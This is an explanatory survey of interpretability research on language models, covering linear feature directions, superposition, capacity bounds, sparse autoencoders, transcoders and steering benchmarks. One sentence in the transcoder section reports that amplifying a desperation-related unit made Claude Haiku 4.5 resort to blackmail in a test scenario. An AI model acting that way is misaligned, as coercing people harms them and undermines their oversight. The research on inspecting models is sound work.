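log(p_queen / p_king) = β log(p_woman / p_man)

for every text.

If the vectors don't span the whole space, the outputs determine only the part of h that affects the logits. The rest can differ in any way, even nonlinearly. For example, the third coordinate in the earlier weather model had no direct effect on the logits. Yet researchers often see parallel lines when they plot the main directions of variation in real models, and large distortions would hide those lines. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the choice of d, the architecture or the training method keeps the distortions small.

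They also prove an all-or-none result for linear probes. Suppose a linear probe on a sentence's hidden state can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" after that sentence. Then such a probe exists for every model with the same output distribution, as long as the relevant directions lie in the part of the space that affects the outputs.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested how well such probes work. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B about features of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, and trained probes to predict the models' answers from hidden states computed without the question. For tense, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's prediction and the model's answer was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. This difference doesn't contradict the theorem, since the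 two models have different output distributions. Llama was bad at recognising subjective statements, but its middle layers encoded its wrong answers roughly linearly, so probes could recover those too.

### Similar outputs don't guarantee similar geometry

No two separately trained models have exactly the same distribution, and the theorem doesn't extend to models whose distributions are only close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) shows that the divergence between two models' distributions can approach zero while the models' hidden states remain quite different.

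The earlier example with "north", "east", "south" and "west" placed around a circle illustrates this. Suppose each text has one right answer, and the hidden state points at that answer's token vector with a length of 10. A second model is the same except that "east" and "south" are swapped. "North" and "south" are opposites in the first model and at right angles in the second. Yet both models give the right answer a probability of 99.99 percent, and the divergence between them is only about 0.0005. Longer hidden states reduce it further.

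No linear map takes the first model's vectors to the second's. In the first model, the vectors of "north" and "south" have the same sum as those of "east" and "west". Any linear map would preserve that equality, but it doesn't hold in the second model. The models' predictions differ only for very unlikely tokens, and the divergence gives those hardly any weight. Two models can therefore score almost equally well on ordinary text even if their features are arranged differently.

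### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that linear features arise from the training loss and the way gradient descent minimises it. They assume that hidden variables, such as a person's gender, determine which words can follow a text.

The role of the loss is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose a text affects the choice between "king" and "queen" only through the probability that the person is female, and the same is true of "man" and "woman". The correct log-odds are then the same for both pairs, so a model that predicts them perfectly must satisfy

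(w_queen − w_king) · h = (w_woman − w_man) · h

for every text. If the hidden states span the whole space, the two differences have to be the same vector.

When the text makes the gender certain, the loss keeps falling as the logits move apart. Many vectors can bring it close to zero, but gradient descent favours some of them. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) explains that researchers call this an implicit bias because it comes from the training objective and the algorithm, with no explicit penalty. In simple classification problems, gradient descent tends towards the direction that separates two groups by the widest margin, so two word pairs that depend on the same groups of texts would tend towards the same direction.

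Jiang and colleagues found linear features in networks trained on artificial data that fit their assumptions, and confirmed some of their predictions in LLaMA-2. The results on artificial data show that the assumptions are enough to produce linear features, but real text may not meet them. Other explanations start from simpler statistics. For example, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry of hierarchies to patterns in which words occur together.

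The log-odds argument also depends on the multiplication by W, so it applies most directly to the final hidden state. It doesn't directly explain the linear hierarchies that Sakata and colleagues found in the middle layers.

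## How can a space hold more features than it has dimensions?

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 features, which seems far too few. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models know of people who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. It proposes that models use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

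### Nearly perpendicular directions

A vector with 4,096 entries, each set to 1/64 or −1/64 by coin flip, has length one. The inner product of two such vectors is the sum of 4,096 terms, each randomly 1/4,096 or −1/4,096. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum typically has a size of about 1/64, or 1/√d in d dimensions. The two vectors are then about one degree from perpendicular.

Much larger overlaps are very rare. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound on the chance that two such vectors overlap by more than μ:

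chance ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

In a space with d = 4,096 dimensions, the probability that two random unit vectors overlap by more than μ = 0.1 is at most about one in 400 million. There is therefore a set of 28,000 vectors in which no two overlap by more than 0.1. Doubling d squares this number of vectors, to about 780 million.

There is also a limit in the other direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the Welch bound, which says that among m vectors of length one, some pair must overlap by at least

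√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

When m is much larger than d, this is close to 1/√d. No arrangement can therefore keep every overlap well below 1/64.

### Interference

Suppose the hidden state is a sum of feature directions a_j, each multiplied by the amount x_j of its feature. The inner product with a_i then gives

a_i · h = x_i + Σ x_j (a_i · a_j)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference on feature i. Only features that are active in the current text contribute to it, so it depends on how many are active and not on how many the model knows.

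With random directions, the contributions have random signs and partly cancel. If k other features are each active with an amount of 1, the interference is typically about √(k/d) in size. If all the contributions had the same sign, it would be about k/√d. The table shows both for d = 4,096. The last column is for a hypothetical model with 100,000 inactive features, where a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5.

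| Other active features | Typical interference | If all signs agree | Inactive features wrongly read as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | practically none |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1 | about 3 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 4 | about 2,300 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 16 | about 16,000 |

Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that any one text activates few of them. This is plausible for language. A recipe, for example, has nothing to do with most people, places or programming languages.

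Sparsity helps most when combined with a nonlinear step. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the hidden state is h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. The method fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is active. The expected squared error is 2p². If the dimension instead stored one feature perfectly and the other was always read as 0, the error would be p. When p is 1 percent, sharing the dimension makes the expected error 50 times smaller.

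Sparsity doesn't improve a purely linear readout here. Half the variance of h always comes from the other feature, so a linear probe can explain at most half the variance of either feature. A linear probe's poor fit is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

### The toy models

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements without being told to. They generated artificial data in which each of m features was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the m numbers into d and tried to restore them:

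h = A x

x′ = ReLU(Aᵀh + c)

The columns of A are the feature directions, and c is a list of constants. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The researchers knew exactly what the features were, which is not the case in a language model.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them with overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU always kept only as many features as it had dimensions, because the interference from an extra feature outweighed the benefit of storing it.

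The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference on inactive features entirely. A slightly negative constant c can also cancel small positive interference, but it shrinks the readings of active features too. The networks therefore tended to learn directions with negative inner products.

A network with one dimension for two features can store only the first, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each option and found that the best one switches abruptly as sparsity or importance changes. Trained networks showed similar jumps.

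In a larger test with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into small groups. Features in different groups were at right angles, so interference stayed within a group. To describe the groups, Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension:

D_i = |a_i|² / Σ_j (â_i · a_j)²

Here â_i is a_i rescaled to length one, and the sum includes i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D_i = 1. The shares D_i clustered at the values for a few regular shapes.

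| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The triangle, for example, holds three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with an amount of 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU restores the input exactly by setting the negative readings to zero. If two features are active, each with an amount of 1, each has a reading of only 1/2. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from a text in which none is active.

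Elhage and colleagues write that the shapes seem "too elegant to be true" and suspect that they are partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The shapes depend on the features being identical. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon much rarer than the others, the network eventually dropped it and rearranged the remaining four into two opposite pairs.

### How many features can a layer hold?

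Garg and colleagues prove how the number of dimensions needed grows. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are stored linearly if the hidden state is h = A x, a sum of feature directions a_i weighted by the feature values x_i. They are linearly readable if each feature also has a probe b_i, which need not equal a_i, such that b_i · h is within ε of x_i. Their theorem requires this accuracy for every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1.

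If any method of reading is allowed, a classical result from the field of compressed sensing applies. Among all the lists of amounts that would produce h, a program picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With a suitable A, this recovers every input exactly, and the number of dimensions need only be of the order

d ~ k log(m/k)

For linear reading, Garg and colleagues show that a number of the order k² log m is enough and that at least the order of

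(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

is necessary. (Both hold for a fixed ε, and the lower bound also assumes that m is large compared with k.) Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the dimensions that compressed sensing needs but roughly quadruples those for linear reading. In both cases, m can grow exponentially with d if k stays fixed.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough gives each feature a random direction and uses that same direction as its probe. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features interfere by at most k × ε/k = ε. The bound on random overlaps shows that such directions exist once d reaches about 4k² ln(m)/ε².

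For 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 features and ε = 0.5, this argument guarantees correct reading only up to k = 4, whereas the table above suggests that dozens of active features usually cause little trouble. The guarantee is stricter because the theorem covers every possible combination of features, including those whose interference all has the same sign. Real texts might never contain the worst combinations.

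The lower bound is harder to prove, because showing that some directions overlap isn't enough when probes and directions can differ. Garg and colleagues look at the table of all inner products b_i · a_j:

1. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. The rank of the table is at most d.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair with an interference above ε/k.
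3. Draw a line between any two features that interfere this much. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that there must be very many lines. Some probe must then respond to at least 2k wrong features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating these k features together produces an error above ε, which contradicts the assumption.

A ReLU or a threshold after each probe doesn't improve the bound for features that are either present or absent. This doesn't conflict with the toy models, which were trained to minimise the average error on sparse data and so could still fail on rare combinations of features.

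### What the bounds leave open

The theorem constrains the inner products between probes and the directions of other features, but it barely constrains the angles between the directions themselves. For example, in the earlier toy model with "king" and "queen", the context directions for female and French are 135 degrees apart, yet both features can be read with the output directions without any interference.

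Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one long vector to all the feature directions and another to all the probes. All the directions are then nearly parallel, as are all the probes, but each feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to its own probe. The probes can still read the features, with d of the same order. If directions and probes must all have a length close to 1, each probe instead nearly coincides with its feature's direction, and different features are nearly perpendicular. The theorem does not determine which arrangement training produces.

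### Computing takes more room than storing

A model also has to compute new features from the stored ones, such as "the text is in French and about cooking". Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that computing features requires more width than storing them. For networks of fixed depth and precision, a design of width d that can be set up to compute any chosen list of such "and" combinations can handle at most about d²/log d of them, whereas the limit on stored features is exponential in d. The bound on computation applies to a design that must work for every list, so a network built for one particular list may need less width.

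It is less clear whether training finds such shared computation. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A follow-up by Bhagat and colleagues found that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. In a third study, a network trained with the usual squared error again computed only half of the features. Training with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, produced a real shared code in which each feature used five to seven neurons.

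### When overlap helps

The calculations so far treat interference as noise, which is reasonable if features occur independently. But in real text, some features often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas". Suppose two features always occur together, and a network stores both in one dimension, each with length 0.71 and the same direction. When both are active, h is 1.41 and each reading is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, half of which comes from the other feature. If only one were active, both would read 0.5.

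Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this with real word statistics in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each chunk as a list of ones and zeros. They trained the network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and restore these lists. The words are the features, so the researchers again knew all the features.

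The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members show the effect most clearly. The network explained more than half of the variance of each word in context, but almost none when the word was the only input. In 81 percent of the test chunks that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the network's reading of it. In similar chunks without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed most false alarms, so filtering and helpful overlap worked together. One could also say that the network hardly stores "Beatles" and instead guesses it from related words, which may be enough for predicting text.

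The words also clustered by meaning instead of spreading out in different directions. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned at 800 after the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Weight decay has this effect because storing 10,000 words separately takes 10,000 directions of length about 1, while capturing only the main patterns of co-occurrence takes much smaller weights.

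A simpler experiment used 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, each correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The geometry therefore depends on both the data and the number of dimensions.

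Elhage and colleagues had also tested correlated features. Their networks stored these features at right angles if there was room and in similar directions if there wasn't. Prieto and colleagues add richer correlations, in which a few patterns account for much of the variation. But their network only reconstructs its input, and they don't claim that it captures everything in a language model's hidden states.

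### Does superposition explain why wider models predict better?

A language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute part of this decrease to overlap between features. They trained versions of the 2022 toy model in which the i-th feature occurred with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and used weight decay to control how many features the network stored.

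With strong weight decay, the network kept roughly the d most frequent features and dropped the others. The loss came from the dropped features and fell as 1/d^(α−1) for α above 1. With negative weight decay, which pushes the feature vectors towards length 1, the network stored all the features, and the loss came mainly from interference. Squared error depends on the squared overlaps between feature vectors, which are about 1/d, so the loss fell roughly as 1/d for many different frequency patterns. It fell faster when a few features were much more frequent than the rest, with α above about 1.5.

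Weight decay reduced superposition in Liu and colleagues' work but encouraged overlap among related words in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' features occur independently, so there are no shared patterns to exploit.

To test the idea on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix W as the feature's direction. They used models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/d. They also fitted the models' losses with

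loss = C / d^a + constant

where the constant covers everything that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. They found a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Doubling the width would then cut the first term by 47 percent. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, for which a model that dropped rare tokens would improve very little with width. The result therefore counts against that alternative.

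It is much weaker evidence that overlap causes the improvement. Random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. Wider models also have more layers and parameters, and the loss fits a power of the parameter count too. Liu and colleagues convert one such fit, from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, into a width exponent of 0.88. They acknowledge that the transformer layers must contribute to the loss, and suggest this contribution shrinks at a similar rate.

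Izzo found that the rank limit doesn't explain the gap between the Pythia models and their training text, which also suggests that the output layer isn't the main source of the gap. If the finding holds beyond his limited set of passages, the main difficulty is computing the right hidden state rather than fitting the tokens into the space.

### Evidence from large models

The output layer provides direct evidence of superposition for tokens. It has far more rows than dimensions, so the rows must overlap, yet the model can still give most tokens the highest score in some context. For the middle layers, the evidence is mostly indirect. Models seem to store information about far more than d things, probes can read many features as directions, and toy networks use superposition under similar conditions. Successful probing and steering support the idea of feature directions, but both would also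 work in a model with fewer features than dimensions.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This alone doesn't show superposition, as Shi and colleagues explain, although researchers often cite it as a sign. If a model stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features' directions don't overlap. Random starting weights can also produce mixed neurons when the space has plenty of room for the features. A neuron's apparent meaning can be misleading too. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the texts that most activated random directions had coherent themes about as often as the texts that most activated trained neurons.

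In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that superposition also affects the weights between features, and that this is a central obstacle to getting from explaining single outputs to explaining a model's computation in general. To demonstrate superposition directly in a middle layer, researchers would have to identify more features than the layer has dimensions and read all of them accurately with one decoder. This requires a list of the model's features, which researchers usually don't have.

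## Can a model's features be extracted automatically?

The sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for listing a model's features. It is trained on many hidden states from ordinary text, without labelled examples, and returns a set of units, each with its own direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes an activation for every unit, and a decoder, which adds up the units' directions in proportion to those activations:

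a = act(E h + b)

ĥ = D a + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are lists of constants, and column i of D is the direction of unit i. The function act sets most activations to zero. Training pulls the reconstruction ĥ towards h while keeping few units active, for example by minimising

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ a_i

where a larger λ makes activity more costly.

Suppose three units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder takes the inner product of each with h = (1.2, 1.6). The results are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If all three units stayed active, the reconstruction would be twice as long as h. The third unit alone reconstructs h exactly, since 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The first two together also reconstruct it exactly, but their activations add up to 2.8 rather than 2.0, so the penalty is lower when only the third is active.

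A Top-K autoencoder enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the K largest activations. With K = 1, it would keep the third unit here. A ReLU autoencoder can set the other two to zero by adding a constant of −1.8, but this shrinks the third activation from 2.0 to 0.2. JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage by leaving an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and setting it to zero otherwise.

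Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 units for Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers. About 80 to 320 of the units were active at a time. Training each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

Researchers first applied the method to small transformers in 2023 and found units including ones for DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the Golden Gate Bridge unit, and OpenAI scaled it up to GPT-4. Paulo and Belrose (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which might even let them check that a model will never lie.

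### From a unit to a label

A unit comes without a name, and there are far too many units for people to name them all. Korznikov and colleagues used a common automatic procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages in which the unit is most active, and have a language model write a short description of what they share.
2. Take 50 other passages that activate the unit and 50 random ones that don't.
3. Give a second model the description and have it guess which passages activate the unit. The share of correct guesses is the label's score.

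The other source of labels is the tokens that a unit promotes. A unit with activation a and direction v adds av to the hidden state, so in the last layer it adds a(w_i · v) to the logit of token i, if the normalisation's divisor stays fixed. Suppose a unit in the weather example is active on passages about clouds, with direction (0, 1) and an activation of 1 after "The weather today was cold and". It adds 1 to the logit of "grey", 0.5 to that of "overcast", and nothing to the other two. Removing it changes h from (2, 1) to (2, 0) and lowers the probability of "grey" from 57 to 42 percent, which is then equal to that of "overcast". For a unit in an earlier layer, this calculation gives only the direct effect, because later layers can respond to the unit too.

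Some concepts can't match any single unit. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if cold, mild and hot texts lie in that order along a line, no single unit can pick out the mild ones. Two units can if one is active on all but the hot texts and the other on all but the cold ones, because only the mild texts activate both. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite group of ReLU units can isolate a concept only if no other data lie inside the convex hull of its examples. One unit can also respond to several unrelated concepts, so a label that fits the texts that activate it most strongly may miss the rest.

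### Following a unit through the model

An autoencoder describes the hidden state at one layer but not how the model computes the next one. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders are meant to describe that computation. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these reconstructions gives a "replacement model". In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), with the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers add each reconstruction's error back in and hold attention weights and normalisation fixed. The outputs then match exactly, though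 the two models may still reach them in different ways.

Labels for such units can mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two transcoder units that are active on the word "green" in similar contexts and promote mostly green-related tokens. Both are active when the prompt asks for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

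The two units have different effects because they feed different later units. The unit that changed the answer connects to units for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to units for the numerical colour codes that web pages use. When the prompt asks for the code for green, inhibiting the second unit changes the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

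Goel and colleagues tested whether such connections help in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the units in each group from most to least likely to steer. The table gives the average position of the right unit, where 0 means it always ranked first and 0.5 is what random ranking would give.

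| Information about each unit | Average position of the right unit |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later units | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard information, the ranking was hardly better than chance, though the researchers had chosen the groups to be confusing. Adding connections improved the ranking, but there were only ten groups and the best result was still far from 0. In a separate test, the researchers looked at several units related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and it was also the only one that, when amplified, made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

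### What the reconstruction misses

Researchers usually measure a reconstruction by its explained variance:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean of h|²)

A JumpReLU autoencoder with 160 active units reached 0.85 on Gemma 2 2B. The missing 15 percent may contain features that the model uses, and a list of the autoencoder's units can't show which ones.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct hidden states well without learning the right units. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 units. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, Top-K,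 recovered 43 percent.

This problem is hard because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere strongly with one another. Even so, when all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 directions, while an autoencoder with a softer sparsity rule recovered 3.

### Different runs find different units

If an autoencoder found the model's own features, retraining it from different random weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-K autoencoders with 32,768 units on an MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the units to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. By this measure, 42 percent of units were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Even with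 nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the units in a typical run appeared in no other run, and some of these had labels with high scores.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that instability is a somewhat milder problem. The researchers trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. About 52 percent of units reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent of them. Removing the units that seldom reappeared harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable units, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units to make up for their lower activity.

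In these tests, a ReLU autoencoder with about as many active units as the Top-K autoencoder had almost no unstable units, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for Top-K.

### Random networks can score well too

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of a similar size and trained autoencoders on the result. In larger models, the labels often scored about as well as those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

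A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors, so a unit can respond to a single word and get an accurate label. In the randomised models, most units responded to one or a few tokens, while units in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A high label score therefore shows that someone can predict when a unit is active, not that the model learned anything. Comparing runs is more informative, because the share of stable units fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a random GPT-2.

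Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they kept each unit's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. This version scored close to a fully trained autoencoder on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), label scores (0.87 against 0.90), finding single units that identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts such as a city's country without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

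The restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, though, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with some direction at right angles to that starting value. Versions with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner test. They did clearly worse at reconstruction (0.58) and editing (0.57 to 0.62), but they matched the trained version at identifying concepts. Success at identifying concepts is therefore very weak evidence that the directions are right, since with tens of thousands of units, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

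### Simple methods often work better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoder units with simpler ways of detecting and steering concepts. It uses 500 concepts from the units' published labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Other methods learn each concept from 144 labelled examples. The simplest, difference in means, takes the average hidden state of texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

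The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
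| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder unit with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Bad labels explain most of the poor detection. When Wu and colleagues used the examples rather than the labels to choose the unit, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though simple word counts scored about as well. Choosing the unit this way did not improve steering.

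Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar result in 2025, when autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts that hadn't appeared in training. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding autoencoders to a set of standard probes did not consistently improve results, even on difficult detection tasks.

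In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled units in Gemma 2 9B by comparing their activity with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site and chose a steering strength for each unit. On several sites, the units steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

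This shows that some units steer well and that the older labels obscured this. It doesn't show that an autoencoder has a good unit for whatever concept a user wants, because the researchers chose concepts they had already found a close match for. The concepts were probably easier too, since prompting also scored higher on them.

### Related features move together

A list of units also shows little about how features relate to one another. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied these relations in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, without using autoencoders. They built each of 32 directions, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between the hidden states of ten pairs of opposites. They compared the positions of 360 words along these directions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.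 The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

Pairs of directions with a high cosine similarity also tended to belong to scales on which people gave similar ratings. Three dimensions captured more than 45 percent of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one. If the directions had all been at right angles to each other, three dimensions would have captured 9 percent.

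The overlaps affected steering. When the researchers pushed the hidden states of "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call a piano soft. Across all pairs of directions, such side effects grew with the cosine between them. A linear readout would show the same interference, but here the change passed through at least half the network before reaching the output, so the result wasn't guaranteed.

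### Spanning or tiling a curved feature

Autoencoders are built on the assumption that every feature is a direction. But some features, such as days of the week and temperatures, seem to lie along curves in the hidden space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how autoencoders handle such features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

Suppose temperature runs along a quarter circle from (1, 0) for cold to (0, 1) for hot. Two units with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct every point exactly, with activations that change smoothly along the curve. These units span the feature. Seven units could instead tile the feature by pointing at places along the curve 15 degrees apart, with only the nearest one active. Their reconstruction is off by at most 13 percent of the vector's length. Tiling takes more units than spanning but can have fewer active at once, here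 one instead of the usual two, which a sparsity rule rewards.

Bhalla and colleagues consider a feature that lies in k dimensions, with k of the units spanning those dimensions. They prove that an ideal encoder with a low reconstruction error will use those k units if no two units in the whole list have a cosine as high as 1/(2k − 1). For k = 2 the limit is one third. Neighbouring units in the tiling example have a cosine of 0.97, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't show that a trained encoder will behave like the ideal one.

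To see what training produces, they embedded 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions and trained Top-K autoencoders with 512 units on mixtures of them. With very few active units, the autoencoders broke the shapes into separate pieces. With about four, small groups of units spanned the shapes. With more, many overlapping units responded to each point, a mixture of spanning and tiling that they call dilution.

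Real autoencoders also dilute curved features, spreading them over more units than are needed to span them. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each curved feature, they added units one at a time, choosing the most useful remaining unit at each step, and measured how well the group reconstructed the feature. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of units needed to span it. In the feature for calendar years, some units were active on years with a particular last digit, and others on years in a particular decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same researchers, shows a temperature curve with a unit labelled for cold weather at one end and a unit labelled for extreme heat at the other.

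The pieces can be put back together to some extent by looking at which units are active together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of active units:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ c_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if unit i is active and −1 if not, c_i accounts for how often it is active, and J_ij measures the direct link between units i and j. Units that span a feature together tend to have positive links, and units that tile it have negative ones, because one replaces another along the curve. Grouping units by these links recovered the curves for temperature and colour and revealed an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Cosines between directions didn't separate the groups, though this comparison covered only nine units from three features. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because units with mixed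 roles blur the links.

### Does tiling explain the failures?

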